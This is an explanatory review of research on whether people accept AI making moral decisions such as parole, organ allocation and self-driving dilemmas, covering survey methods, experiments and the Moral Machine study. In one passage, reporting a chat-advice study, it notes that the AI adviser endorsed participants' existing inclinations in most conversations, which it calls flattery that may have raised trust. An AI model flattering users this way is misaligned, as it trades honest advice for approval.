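# Who accepts AI making moral decisions: lasting differences between people and cultures, and what they mean for public-sector use

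## What counts as a moral decision by AI, and what a stable difference would be

A moral decision settles a question about someone's life, liberty, care, punishment or fair share when people disagree about what is right. Examples include whether a prisoner goes free, who receives a donated kidney, and when doctors stop a treatment. Judges, doctors and benefits officers regularly make such decisions, and in that sense they hold moral roles. Computer systems now take part in some of these decisions, and people differ widely in how far they accept this. Psychologists and political scientists study who objects, on what grounds, whether the same people keep objecting year after year, and whether countries differ as much as their averages suggest. The answers are of practical use to governments because citizens can rarely choose a different court or benefits office.

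### A parole case and two questions

Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old who uses a wheelchair, had served more than half of a 20-year sentence for drug offences in Louisiana and was preparing for a parole hearing in September 2024. Two months before it, prison officials told him that he no longer qualified. A computerised score called TIGER had rated him a moderate risk of reoffending, and a new state law allowed only prisoners rated low risk to go before the parole board. ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, reported his case in April 2025 alongside that of Alonzo Allen, who had the same score and a similar criminal history. Allen had his hearing in 2021, when the board still treated the score as one of many considerations. A warden praised his work on his addictions, a board member wondered aloud whether the score might be wrong about him, and the board voted unanimously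 to release him.

TIGER is fairly simple technology. Louisiana State University, whose researchers helped build it, describes checking newer versions with logistic regression, a long-established statistical method for estimating the chance of a yes-or-no outcome. Most of the dispute about TIGER would remain even if a far more capable system replaced it.

Whether an AI should make a moral decision is a separate question from what it should decide. Two people could read Alexander's whole file and agree that he should stay in prison, but disagree about who may make that decision. One might be content for it to rest on the score alone. The other might think that the state may refuse a man his freedom only after people have listened to him, even if they would reach the same result as the score. Two other readers might both be happy to let a machine decide but disagree about whether it should consider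 his age and illness or only his record.

Real objections tend to mix complaints about how a score is calculated with complaints about letting it decide. Megan Stevenson, an economist and criminal justice professor, told ProPublica that TIGER's use of past employment counts against people from poor neighbourhoods, who had fewer chances of work. A different formula could meet that complaint. Keith Jones, a former member of the parole board, asked, "Why have a parole board?", which questions whether a score should have the power to decide. But he also complained that prisoners have no control over the score, and a formula that gave credit for classes and good conduct would address that. A poll that asked both critics only whether they approved of the law would record the same answer from each.

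Value alignment is the task of finding out which goals and priorities people want a machine to follow and building them in. Bonnefon, Rahwan and Shariff (2023), in *The Moral Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, review this work, including the Moral Machine, an online experiment on whom a self-driving car should save when it cannot avoid a crash. They also give a reason to let machines make tragic choices, whatever the machines would choose. Such choices distress the people who make them, sometimes for years, and bring them blame whichever option they pick, while a machine does not suffer. Bigman and Gray (2018), in *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, suggest that people may be reluctant to accept this because moral convictions are unusually strong and rooted in emotion, so people who are willing to hand over other decisions may not hand over moral ones.

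A decision needs more than serious consequences to count as a moral one. Bonnefon and colleagues call a machine an implicit moral machine if its mistakes can hurt people, and an explicit one if it has to resolve a moral dilemma. A program that looks for skin cancer is implicit, because a missed tumour may kill but everyone agrees on what a correct answer would be. A program that matches kidney donors with patients is explicit, because it must weigh a patient's age against time on the waiting list and the chance of finding another donor, and people disagree about the weights. TIGER's output is a prediction, like the cancer program's, but acting on it raises a dispute about justice. Experts told ProPublica that tools of this kind can predict that 40 in 100 prisoners will reoffend without identifying which 40, so somebody has to decide whether to hold the other 60 as well.

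*Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (Nyilasy, Hito and colleagues, 2026) also distinguishes making moral decisions from "moral compliance", which means upholding rules that others have already settled. In its example, an AI checks a clothing firm's suppliers against a ban on forced labour but isn't asked whether forced labour is wrong. TIGER only partly fits this description. Louisiana's officials could say that the software just applies a rule made by the legislature. But while hardly anyone disputes the ban on forced labour, people do dispute the rule that a moderate-risk prisoner gets no hearing, and applying it determines whether he has any chance of going home.

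### Four levels of control

"An AI decides" can describe quite different arrangements. Baumann, Urman and colleagues offered Swiss respondents a choice of four arrangements in surveys in January–February 2022 and July–August 2023 (*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom*, 2025). The parole examples below are illustrations.

| Level of control | Who does what | In a parole case |
|---|---|---|
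| Human alone | A person decides, without any AI | The board reads the file and hears the prisoner |
| Human with AI advice | A person decides after an AI has suggested an answer | The board sees a risk score and may disregard it |
| AI with human oversight | An AI decides; a person always checks and can step in | Software grants or refuses parole and an official reviews each result |
| AI alone | An AI decides automatically | Software grants or refuses parole and nobody reviews the result |

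Engineers call a person who decides with AI advice "in the loop" and a person who supervises an AI's decisions "on the loop".

Louisiana has moved between these levels. From 2018 the parole board received the score as advice. Since 2024 the score alone has barred prisoners with moderate or high ratings from parole, while those with low ratings still go before a human board, which must now agree unanimously to release them. The score can therefore rule out parole without any human judging the prisoner's case, but it cannot grant parole. A later ProPublica report on Governor Jeff Landry's first two years in office found that the rule was still in force and that Louisiana was still the only state to have it. Jones and two other former board members said they did not object to the score as one factor among many. Asking them whether they accepted "AI in parole decisions" would not have captured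 that view.

The two middle levels are the hardest to define. The European Union's AI Act requires that people be able to oversee high-risk systems effectively, but Baumann and colleagues point out that it describes this oversight only in general terms. An official who has one minute for each file and must justify every departure from the software's suggestion formally makes the decision, but respondents who choose "human with AI advice" probably imagine an official with more control over it.

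In *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk*, Michel and Siegrist (2026) used a slider instead of fixed levels. In March 2025, participants in German-speaking Switzerland set it between "100% human" and "100% AI" for 17 tasks, including delivering a court judgment. A slider captures finer differences than fixed levels, but a setting of 50 does not show whether the human or the AI makes the final decision, which is most of what matters in a courtroom.

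### Acceptance, trust and use

Acceptance means judging it permissible for AI to make or share in a decision. It is easy to confuse with trusting or using AI. *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of more than 48,000 people in 47 countries and dates its latest round to 2024. It defines trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to an AI system because one expects it to work well, for example by relying on its output or giving it personal data. Respondents reported separately how willing they were to trust AI, how far they accepted or approved of its use, and how often they intentionally used it.

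A person can show one of these without the others. A prisoner may trust TIGER's arithmetic and still believe that no formula should keep him from a hearing. A woman whose husband needs a kidney may accept that an algorithm ranks the waiting list, because something has to rank it and the rules seem fair to her, yet not trust an AI enough to follow its medical advice. A benefits officer may use a system every day only because her manager insists. Use in particular is a poor guide to attitudes in the public sector, where people can't always refuse a system the way customers can refuse a product. Alexander, for example, never chose to use TIGER.

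Researchers often don't separate these ideas. *Understanding Users’ Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Applications*, a literature review, covers studies of "acceptance" that measured people's actual behaviour, their intention to use or buy something, their satisfaction, and in 14 papers their trust. Baumann and colleagues also define acceptance broadly enough to include willingness to buy or try a technology. But they asked respondents how acceptable they would find it if an AI system made a given decision, such as whether to release a prisoner, and that question fits the narrow meaning well. In surveys on this subject, the wording of the question is a better guide to what was measured than the name of the scale.

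### Two meanings of "stable"

*Key insights from studies on the stability of personality disorders* (d'Huart, Seker and colleagues, 2023) defines two kinds of stability that psychologists distinguish. Mean-level stability is high when a group's average stays the same over time. Rank-order stability is high when people keep their positions relative to one another, so that those who scored higher than others at the start still do later.

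In a hypothetical example, five people rate how acceptable it is for an AI to decide parole applications, from 0 (never acceptable) to 100 (fully acceptable), and rate it again two years later.

| Person | First rating | Second rating | Change | Rank, both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 85 | 78 | −7 | 1 |
| Ben | 70 | 62 | −8 | 2 |
| Chloe | 55 | 40 | −15 | 3 |
| Dev | 40 | 32 | −8 | 4 |
| Ewa | 25 | 13 | −12 | 5 |
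| **Average** | **55** | **45** | **−10** | |

The average has fallen by ten points, but the order is unchanged. Researchers usually measure rank-order stability as the correlation between the two sets of ratings, which has a maximum of 1. Here it is about 0.99; d'Huart and colleagues report a convention that treats correlations from 0.5 to 0.8 as high. If the order had reversed instead, with Ana at 25, Ewa at 85, and Ben and Dev trading places, the average would have stayed at 55 and the correlation would have been −1.

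Now suppose a government counts everyone who scores below 50 as an objector. In the first round, the objectors are Dev and Ewa. In the second, Chloe joins them, so the objectors go from a minority to a majority, even though everyone's rank stays the same. The averages would not show that Dev and Ewa objected both times. This matters a good deal for public decisions, because a minority in which the same people lose every time is in a different position from one whose members change.

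Both measures describe the whole group. *Changing or stable?*, a study of adolescents and social media, points out that neither shows how particular individuals change. For example, neither shows that Chloe's rating fell twice as far as Ana's. Careless answers and vague questions also lower the correlation, so a low figure may reflect poor measurement rather than real change, though statistical models can partly separate the two. Measuring rank-order stability requires surveying the same people again, because two polls of different people only allow a comparison of averages.

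Even a high correlation doesn't show why the ratings held. *Understanding the intention-behavior gap* divides the durability of an attitude into persistence over time and resistance to change. Ewa's opinion may have persisted because nobody gave her a reason to reconsider it. To test its resistance, a researcher could give her good evidence that the AI makes fewer mistakes than the board, or explain how it works, and then ask again. If her rating jumps, her objection was based on a belief about performance and will probably fade as AI improves. If it stays the same, she may object on principle, meaning she says she would object even if AI gave better results.

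Recent changes in AI provide a rough test of whether differences in attitudes are stable. The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 put capable AI in front of the general public, and the systems have improved enormously since then. The dates of fieldwork matter a great deal because attitudes measured in 2019 were attitudes to different systems.

"Better results" are hard to define and measure for moral decisions. A parole board can count the people it released who reoffended, but not the people it kept in prison who would have stayed out of trouble. People who disagree about what is right will also disagree about how to weigh one kind of error against the other. Experimenters can tell respondents to assume that the AI performs better, but their findings then depend on whether respondents believe it.

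### From a national gap to a cultural difference

Suppose the average rating is 55 in one country and 45 in another. People within each country also differ, and a standard deviation of 25 points (roughly, the typical distance from the national average) would not be surprising on such a scale. The between-country share is the fraction of the total variation that lies between countries rather than within them. With samples of equal size, the variance between the countries is 5² = 25 and the variance within them is 25² = 625, so the share is 25/650, or about 4%. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the less accepting country will give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other country nearly four times in ten. Even if the ten-point gap is real, knowing which of the two countries someone comes from therefore helps very little in predicting their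 rating. For a similar reason, *Cross-Cultural Differences and Similarities in Human Value Instantiation*, a study of how people in different countries understand values, cautions against equating a culture with a country.

The gap may not be real, either. *Clusters of cultures*, on attitudes to family and gender in Europe, describes two complications in comparing national averages. People in different countries may understand the same question differently. For example, "AI" might make people think of a chatbot in one country and a police camera in another. People may also use the answer scale differently whatever the question, some favouring the extremes and others the middle. *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons* (Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser, 2024) raises this second worry about a published link between countries' modernisation and their people's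 experiences of love. Researchers therefore look for evidence of measurement invariance, meaning that a questionnaire measures the same thing in the same way in each group.

A real gap is also hard to explain, partly because nations are not independent data points (*Cross-national analyses require additional controls to account for the non-independence of nations*). Denmark, Norway and Sweden share so much history that a pattern found in all three is closer to one observation than to three. Populations also differ in age, schooling and experience with AI. Someone who would welcome an AI judge because the local judges take bribes is expressing a view about judges, and reducing corruption in the courts might change that view within a few years. A convincing case for a cultural difference needs comparable questions, a gap that remains after adjusting for who answered them, and a measured norm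 or value that accounts for the gap. Showing that the difference lasts also requires measuring it again later.

### What each kind of evidence can show

Experiments that hold the outcome fixed and vary only who decides can isolate an objection to AI making the decision, and experiments that vary the AI's accuracy can test how firm that objection is. These experiments seldom follow participants for long. The Moral Machine data show what people want a car to choose, but not whether they want a car to make such choices at all. Cross-national surveys can measure differences between countries, though they often measure trust or general approval rather than acceptance of particular moral decisions. Questionnaires that cover many moral roles can show whether the people who reject AI judges also reject AI doctors and benefits officers. If they do, the answers may reflect a latent factor, a single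 unobserved attitude. Measuring rank-order stability requires questioning the same people more than once.

Systems already in use, like Louisiana's, provide evidence of what governments delegate and how the people affected respond. Whether a government may go ahead while a minority keeps objecting is a question of democratic legitimacy, which concerns whether citizens should accept a public decision as binding even when they disagree with it. Surveys can measure how many people object and how firmly, but deciding what the government may do also requires a moral argument.

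## Experiments on why people object to machines making moral decisions

To find out whether people mind a machine making a decision, psychologists usually write two versions of the same story, one with a human in charge and one with a machine, and randomly assign each participant to read one of them. Because the assignment is random, a large gap between the two groups' answers must come from the decider or from what readers assume about it. Yochanan Bigman and Kurt Gray used this method in *People are Averse to Machines Making Moral Decisions*, a set of nine studies, and later researchers have borrowed their questions or challenged their conclusion. The participants lived in the United States and Canada and typically earned 20 or 30 cents each on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. The journal accepted the paper in August 2018, so all the answers were collected more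 than four years before ChatGPT was released.

### A human or a machine in charge

Bigman and Gray measured acceptance by asking participants how much they agreed with three statements: that it was appropriate for the decider to make these decisions, that the decider should be the one to make them, and that the decider should be forbidden from making them (scored in reverse). They averaged the answers to get a score from 1 to 5. Each study in the table recruited about 240 people, except the drone study with two outcomes, which recruited 485.

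| Decision | Outcome in the story | Human's score | Machine's score | Gap in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-and-death choices while driving | None given | 4.33 | 2.80 | 1.60 |
| Parole | None given | 3.42 | 1.80 | 1.61 |
| Risky surgery on a child | The child dies | 2.81 | 1.91 | 0.79 |
| Drone strike | The missile misses a terrorist and kills four children | 2.97 | 1.69 | 1.26 |
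| Drone strike | Half read that it failed, half that it succeeded | 3.53 | 1.90 | About 1.5 |
| Risky surgery on a child | The child recovers | 3.43 | 2.71 | 0.62 |

Psychologists conventionally call a gap of 0.8 standard deviations large, and most of these gaps are well above that. The smallest come from the surgery story. In it, a car has hit a boy, who will probably stay paralysed. An operation could repair his spinal cord but has a 5% chance of killing him, and nobody can reach his parents in time. Either a doctor or a computer system decides to operate.

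People might object to the machine only because they imagine it choosing badly, so the later studies state the outcome. When the drone strike succeeded, participants gave higher scores to both the human officer and the machine, and the gap between them did not change reliably. Even the successful strike injured some civilians, so Bigman and Gray also wrote a surgery story with a purely happy ending, in which the patient lives and regains control of his body. Participants still preferred the doctor to have made the decision.

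This is good evidence that the objection doesn't depend on a bad result, but weaker evidence that it has nothing to do with performance. The statements were about "these decisions" in general, so a participant could be glad that Jason recovered and still suspect that HealthComp's decision worked out by luck.

The stories also weren't perfectly matched. In the parole study, the human committee was made up of legal and mental health experts and community representatives, while the machine was a supercomputer that government agencies used for "calculations, estimates, and decision-making". Participants read that parole depends partly on the prisoner's remorse and on emotional testimony from victims, which gave them a reason to doubt the computer's competence at this job. Some of the other stories described the machine as "totally lacking in emotional compassion". Bigman and Gray reran the failed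 drone strike without that phrase, and the scores barely changed (2.77 for the officer and 1.65 for the machine). They didn't include non-moral decisions for comparison, so their results can't show that the aversion is specific to moral decisions.

### Whether a missing mind is the reason

Bigman and Gray explain these objections in terms of mind perception. Earlier research had found that people judge minds on two dimensions, agency (thinking, planning and self-control) and experience (feelings such as pain and fear). If people believe that moral decisions require both thinking and feeling, they should object to machines that seem to think little and feel nothing. Participants saw machines this way. In the parole study, they rated the committee 3.88 out of 5 for thinking and 3.70 for feeling, and the computer 2.73 and 1.20.

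Bigman and Gray used mediation analysis to estimate how much of the gap in acceptance between human and machine deciders is associated with these ratings. The method estimates how much lower people rate the machine's mind than the human's, and how much acceptance rises with each extra point of perceived mind among people who read about the same decider. Multiplying the two numbers gives the part of the gap associated with perceived mind. In the parole study, ratings of thinking accounted for about 0.8 points of the 1.6-point gap and ratings of feeling for about 0.2, leaving about 0.6 unexplained. For the failed surgery and the failed drone strike, the unexplained part was too small to distinguish from zero. For the successful surgery, only ratings of thinking accounted for a detectable part of the gap.

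This kind of analysis would have counted against mind perception as an explanation if people who credited the computer with more thinking had been no more willing to let it decide. But it can't establish that mind perception causes the objection, because Bigman and Gray randomly assigned which decider people read about, not how much mind they saw in it. Someone who dislikes the idea of a computer deciding parole may rate its ability to think lower for that reason. A general distaste for computers could also lower both that rating and people's willingness to let the computer decide. If the researchers had asked how much participants liked the decider, the answers would probably have "mediated" the gap too. The role of perceived feeling is also hard to test, because nearly everyone rated the machines' capacity to feel close to the minimum, which leaves little variation to analyze.

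Nyilasy and colleagues had the same problem when they tested a different explanation. In a story about a bank, 299 participants gave better evaluations when an AI rather than a human checked that the bank followed its ethical rules (5.24 against 4.21 on a seven-point scale). They also suspected the AI less of ulterior motives, and a mediation analysis linked this lower suspicion to the better evaluations. The researchers then told some of 601 new participants that the AI or the human had previously put profit ahead of ethics. If the AI's advantage came from its apparent lack of ulterior motives, a bad record on both sides should have reduced it. But the AI's advantage in people's willingness to buy the company's shoes barely changed, from 0.32 points without the bad record to 0.30 with it. The test was flawed, because participants still suspected the human more than the AI when both had a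 bad record. A mediation analysis of the same data again supported the explanation, even though the predicted change had not happened.

Changing how much mind the decider seems to have is therefore a better test. Bigman and Gray did this with a human decider, asking 485 people about a Colonel Jones who had a high or low capacity for thinking and a high or low capacity for feeling. A high capacity raised his acceptance score by about half a point (from 2.71 to 3.27 for thinking and from 2.76 to 3.24 for feeling). So a decider's apparent mind does affect whether people accept its authority, at least when the decider is human. This may not carry over to machines, because an officer who can't think clearly is bad at his job, while a computer may do the job well without a human mind. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) describes an experiment that varied the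 autonomy of an imaginary AI assistant and measured how much mind people saw in it. Its other measures were moral concern for the AI, perceived threat and support for bans on advanced AI, so it doesn't test whether seeing more mind in an AI makes people more willing to let it decide.

### Three attempts to reduce the aversion

In their last three studies, Bigman and Gray returned to Jason's operation and tried to make HealthComp more acceptable. The most successful change was limiting it to advice. They asked 100 people to choose between HealthComp, Dr Jones, and Dr Jones with advice from HealthComp. Only 4 chose HealthComp alone, while 64 chose the doctor with advice. The other 32 chose the doctor alone, preferring to leave the machine out even when a human would make the final decision.

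In another study, 240 participants heard a recording of HealthComp, which either spoke in a flat computer voice and said it had no emotions, or spoke expressively and said it had them. The expressive version raised ratings of its capacity to feel from 1.14 to 1.95, but acceptance barely moved (2.29 and 2.43, a difference that could easily be chance). Bigman and Gray suggest that seeming to have more of a mind made the emotional machine more acceptable, but that being unnerving cancelled this out. They call the result inconclusive. Because even the expressive version scored below 2 out of 5 for feeling, the study is weak evidence of how people would treat an AI they believed could really feel. Voice systems have also improved a lot since 2018, so a repeat might turn out differently.

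The effect of expertise depended heavily on how the researchers asked the question. When 201 people chose between Dr Jones and HealthComp, 7% chose HealthComp if both had a 75% success rate, and 72% did if HealthComp's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%. Bigman and Gray then asked 482 other people to rate only one decider each, with a success rate of either 75% or 95%, and told everyone that doctors averaged 75%. The success rate made no detectable difference to these ratings. HealthComp's average rating was 2.49 and the doctor's was 2.94. People rated even the 95% machine slightly lower than the 75% doctor, though that difference fell just short of statistical significance.

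One reason may be that people give more weight to a success rate when they can compare it with a lower one. The two versions also asked different questions. A person can pick HealthComp as the better of two options for Jason and still think it rather inappropriate for a computer to make such decisions. A health service that wanted public support could get quite different answers from the same population by choosing which question to ask.

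### Rules, utilitarian advice and unnatural uses

An AI's task also affects how people react to it. Nyilasy and colleagues tested their distinction between moral decision-making and moral compliance by asking 302 Americans to imagine a clothing company that wanted to avoid forced labour. Half were told that the company had already adopted outside standards and needed someone to apply them (compliance). The others were told that it needed someone to decide what its standards should be (decision-making). Participants then used a slider to show whether a human or an AI would produce more ethical outcomes in the job, with 100 the strongest preference for the AI. The average was 46.9 for compliance and 34.5 for decision-making.

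Participants rated the AI higher in the compliance job, but both averages were below the midpoint of 50, so on average they did not favour it over the human in either job. Their written reasons fit the difference. In the compliance group, 35% mentioned that an AI has no ulterior motives, compared with 18% in the decision-making group. Comments that moral questions need a human came from 33% of the compliance group and 52% of the decision-making group. The slider measured expected ethical results, not whether it was permissible to give an AI the job, so it is only indirect evidence about acceptance.

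People might also distrust machines because they expect them to be utilitarian, meaning that they favour whatever does the most good overall, even if it harms someone. Myers and Everett (2025), in *People expect artificial moral advisors to be more utilitarian*, tested this in four studies with 2,604 participants. In one, 1,008 people in the United Kingdom read about dilemmas such as whether to smother a crying baby so that soldiers don't find everyone hiding in a cellar. An AI or a human expert then recommended for or against killing one person to save others, and the reasons for each recommendation were the same whether the adviser was an AI or a human. Participants trusted the AI less than the human, were less willing to rely on it in future, and were more willing to blame someone who followed its advice. They also trusted utilitarian advisers less than non-utilitarian ones once the researchers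 adjusted for whether participants agreed with the advice.

Utilitarian reasoning doesn't explain the distrust of AI, though, because the AI lost trust whichever advice it gave. In a second study, with 1,030 participants, non-utilitarian advice surprised people more when it came from an AI. After adjusting for agreement, Myers and Everett found that recommending a killing for the greater good reduced trust in a human adviser more than in an AI. People seem to expect an AI to count lives, and to hold this against it a little less than they would against a human.

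Their most useful result for interpreting Bigman and Gray is that participants who agreed with an AI's advice were less confident of agreeing with its next piece of advice than participants who agreed with a human's. If people treat an AI's good judgment as a fluke, telling them that one operation succeeded won't remove their doubts about its performance. Part of the aversion that remained even when Jason recovered could therefore be doubt about the AI's reliability.

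*Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI* (Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) examined why people object to AI across 100 uses, from everyday office help to determining criminal sentences. Each of the 589 American participants rated 12 of these uses. They ticked whether they thought each use was risky, beneficial to someone, dishonest, unnatural, or likely to reduce accountability, then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. Average acceptability ranged from 1.31 for letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons to 6.01 for thanking an AI assistant.

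The share of people who ticked each of the five qualities predicted 91.4% of the variation in average acceptability between uses. Eriksson and colleagues tested this by leaving out one use at a time and predicting its rating from the other 99. Risk and benefit alone predicted 69.6%, so likely harms and gains leave out a good deal of what people care about. Among uses by organisations, perceived unnaturalness and dishonesty had the most weight, and reduced accountability also mattered. The same participants supplied both sets of ratings, and somebody who dislikes a use may tick the bad qualities for that reason. The researchers therefore averaged the ticks of people who accepted a use with those of people who rejected it, and the qualities still predicted 46.6%. Having a mind is not among the five qualities, though "unnatural" may capture some of the same discomfort.

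### When people choose the AI

Other experiments have found that people turn to AI with moral questions more readily than to another person. In *Trusting machines with morality*, Hüholt and Szech (2026) gave participants a choice between two donations. The default was a $5 donation that would buy a mosquito net for one child. Participants could switch to a $7 donation that would provide vitamin A for seven children. Either might save a life, and the researchers paid out one in ten donations. Before choosing, some participants could delegate the decision to an AI, and others could delegate it to another participant. Those who delegated would not learn the result.

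In the first study, with 800 people who were mostly students in Karlsruhe, 17% delegated when the delegate was an AI and 6.75% when it was a human. In a second study of 894 Germans and 3,949 Americans, the figures were 27.8% for the AI and 18.3% for the human. The preference for the AI did not differ reliably between the two countries. Hüholt and Szech told participants nothing about how the AI worked or how good it was, and they argue that this information would probably have made it even more popular.

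Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, studied advice instead. Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of any winnings to give to a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision in a live chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, while others received no advice. After exclusions, 572 people remained, including the human advisers. Participants rated the AI as far more trustworthy and rational than the human advisers, by more than 0.9 standard deviations on both measures. But donations did not differ reliably between the groups, averaging £25.80 after talking to the AI, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 without advice.

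The conversations help explain both results. The AI wrote an average of 525 words and the human advisers 65. The AI gave more facts and reasons, and it endorsed what the participant was inclined to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the humans. But when advisers suggested an amount, it was nearly the same for the AI and the humans, about £36. Only 64% of the people who talked to a human believed that they had, but the main findings held when the researchers analysed those people separately.

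### Blame, role and hypothetical questions

Myers and Everett found that people trust an AI adviser less than a human one, but Maier and colleagues found the opposite. The most likely reason is that Myers and Everett gave both advisers the same words, while Maier and colleagues let each adviser write its own. People can rate advice lower because it comes from an AI and still prefer an AI's advice when it is more careful than a stranger's. The AI's flattery may also have led people to trust it more.

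The conflict between Bigman and Gray's results and the delegation experiments is harder to resolve. To explain it, Hüholt and Szech suggest that people use AI to get rid of responsibility. If so, people should delegate more when the decision is real, and they did. When donations were real, 29.7% delegated to the AI, compared with 25.9% when donations were hypothetical. Participants who could delegate a real decision to an AI also rated its moral abilities slightly higher than those with a hypothetical decision did (2.81 against 2.63 out of 5). There was no such difference among participants who could delegate to a human. Hüholt and Szech take this as a sign that people convince themselves of the AI's moral abilities so that they can delegate with a clear conscience.

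This evidence is suggestive but modest. Wanting to escape responsibility can't by itself explain why delegation to a human fell from 20.7% to 15.9% when the decision became real. In another version of the task, the choice was which of two donations to destroy. That ought to make responsibility more unpleasant, but people did not delegate reliably more often. When people in the first study explained why they had delegated to the AI, 44% wrote that it would make a better decision and 19% mentioned handing over responsibility, though people may not admit to avoiding blame. Participants in the hypothetical version who kept the decision never had to make it, so some of the extra delegation in the real version may have been to save effort.

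Whether an experiment finds an aversion to AI can also depend on the dilemma and on whether it measures blame or acceptance. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Moral Judgments of Human vs. AI Agents in Moral Dilemmas*, asked undergraduates about a runaway trolley that will kill five people unless someone diverts it towards one. The students blamed an AI more than a railway worker (44 against 32 out of 100) but judged its behaviour no less permissible. When the dilemma involved pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, judgements of the AI and the human did not reliably differ.

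Hypothetical wording explains some of the conflict with Bigman and Gray's results. People delegated to the AI more often than to the human, by about 14 percentage points when the donation was real and 5 when it was hypothetical, so hypothetical decisions may understate AI's appeal to people making real ones. But even the hypothetical version favoured the AI, so something else must account for the reversal.

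The role of the AI, and the human alternative to it, probably matter more. Bigman and Gray asked onlookers whether a machine should have authority over somebody else's life, and compared it with a doctor, an officer or a panel of experts. Hüholt and Szech put participants in charge and compared the AI with an anonymous stranger. In every version, at least 70% of participants kept the decision for themselves, so most still chose a human decider. In Maier and colleagues' study, participants could ignore the AI. Interviews in *A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (2026) fit this account. One participant, asked about the AI's influence, replied, "I am unquestionably superior to AI." Participants who had seen an AI's reasoning about a moral question described it as a guide but felt that the choice remained theirs.

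No experiment has varied the AI's role, the human alternative and the stakes together, so this explanation rests on comparing studies that also differ in other ways. If it is right, the popularity of AI advice is weak evidence that people would accept AI in parole decisions, because a prisoner cannot choose whether to delegate his case and cannot ignore the answer.

### What an average can't show

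All these experiments compare group averages, and very different populations can produce the same average. The 1.6-point gap in the parole study could reflect a mild reservation shared by everyone, if each participant would have scored the computer 1.6 points lower than the committee. It could also reflect firm objections from 40% of participants, who would have scored the computer four points lower, while the other 60% saw no difference. Each participant rated only one decider, so the results can't show which is the case.

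In studies that report how widely answers varied, often few participants answered close to the average. On Nyilasy and colleagues' slider, the compliance answers averaged 46.9, with a standard deviation of 38 points. Answers scattered evenly from 0 to 100 would have a standard deviation of about 29, so participants must have been sharply divided, with many putting the slider near one end or the other. The difference between the compliance and decision-making jobs accounted for about 3% of the variation in answers, while participants' general attitudes to AI, measured after the slider, accounted for about 17%.

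Eriksson and colleagues' results have a similar limit, because their 91.4% refers to average ratings of different uses. Among individual ratings, differences between uses accounted for 36.7% of the variation, and the rest came from differences between people, their reactions to particular uses, and chance. We know that people on average find AI sentencing unnatural, but not who finds it intolerable. Bigman and Gray asked their participants once, about one operation, so we also don't know whether the 32 people who wanted Dr Jones to decide without any advice from HealthComp would have rejected an AI judge too, or given the same answer a year later.

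## The Moral Machine and what it shows about cultures

Most of the experiments described so far recruited people from one or two countries, so they are little help in comparing cultures. In the Moral Machine, an online game, players from around the world decided whom a self-driving car should save when its brakes fail. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reported 39.61 million decisions by about 2.3 million people in 233 countries and territories. The data run from 23 June 2016 to 20 December 2017, ending almost five years before the release of ChatGPT.

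### How the game worked

Each screen showed two pictures with the question "What should the self-driving car do?", and the player had to click on one. In one picture the car stayed on course, and in the other it swerved. Either way it killed a group of one to five characters and spared another. In one dilemma, staying on course would kill two elderly men and an elderly woman who were crossing against the signal. Swerving would kill the car's three passengers, a man, a woman and a boy.

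The software drew the characters from a cast of 20 that included a pregnant woman, a homeless person, two executives, a criminal, a dog and a cat. A session consisted of 13 dilemmas. Two dilemmas tested each of six attributes: species, number of lives, age, gender, fitness and social status. The remaining dilemma was completely random. To isolate an attribute, the software matched the two groups in other ways. In an age dilemma, for example, a boy on one side always had a man or an elderly man as his counterpart on the other, never a woman.

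Three more attributes varied at random in all the dilemmas: whether the car had to swerve to save a group, whether the people in the group were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. This made about 26 million dilemmas possible. Players also had to weigh attributes against each other, for example when an elderly woman was crossing legally and a young one was not.

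Anyone could play, and the researchers did not try to recruit a cross-section of any country. Of the about 586,000 players who gave details about themselves, only 27% were women, and most had been to college and were in their 20s or 30s.

### How much one attribute matters

Awad and colleagues summarised the choices with a statistic called the average marginal component effect. It measures how far one attribute shifts a group's chance of being spared, averaged over everything else that varied. For age, the calculation is:

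effect of youth = (chance that players spare the younger group) − (chance that they spare the older group)

The difference between the younger and older groups' chances of being spared was 0.49. Exactly one group survived each age dilemma, so the two chances must add up to 1, which means that players spared the younger group about 75% of the time and the older group about 25%. The software assigned the other attributes at random, so this gap can't be due to older characters jaywalking more often. By the same arithmetic, the effect of 0.06 for staying on course means that players chose it about 53% of the time.

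The size of an effect depends partly on the experiment's design. If half of the young groups had faced other young groups, and half of the older groups had faced other older groups, the average chance of survival in those dilemmas would have been 50% whatever players thought about age. Overall, young groups' chance of survival would have fallen to about 62% and older groups' chance would have risen to about 38%. The effect would have halved to about 0.25 without any change in players' opinions. The effect of 0.49 is also an average, so it doesn't show how many people favour the young.

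### Shared preferences and three groups of countries

Players worldwide most strongly preferred saving humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. They also tended to favor people crossing legally over jaywalkers, executives over homeless people, fit people over large ones, and women over men. When a single character's life was at stake, criminals ranked between dogs and cats.

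Awad and colleagues divided the players who had completed the survey by age, gender, education, income, politics and religion. Every group had these same preferences, and the groups differed only in how strong the preferences were. Men, for instance, preferred to save women, though less strongly than women did.

The researchers compared the 130 countries with at least 100 players by calculating all nine effects for each. An algorithm then grouped the most similar countries and kept merging the most similar groups until they formed a single tree with three main branches.

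| Cluster | Countries it includes | Preferences that stood out |
|---|---|---|
| Western | North America and much of Europe | Stronger for staying on course |
| Eastern | Japan, Taiwan, Indonesia, Pakistan, Saudi Arabia | Weaker for saving the young and people of higher status |
| Southern | Latin America, France and some territories with French ties | Stronger for saving the young, women, the fit and people of higher status; weaker for saving humans over pets |

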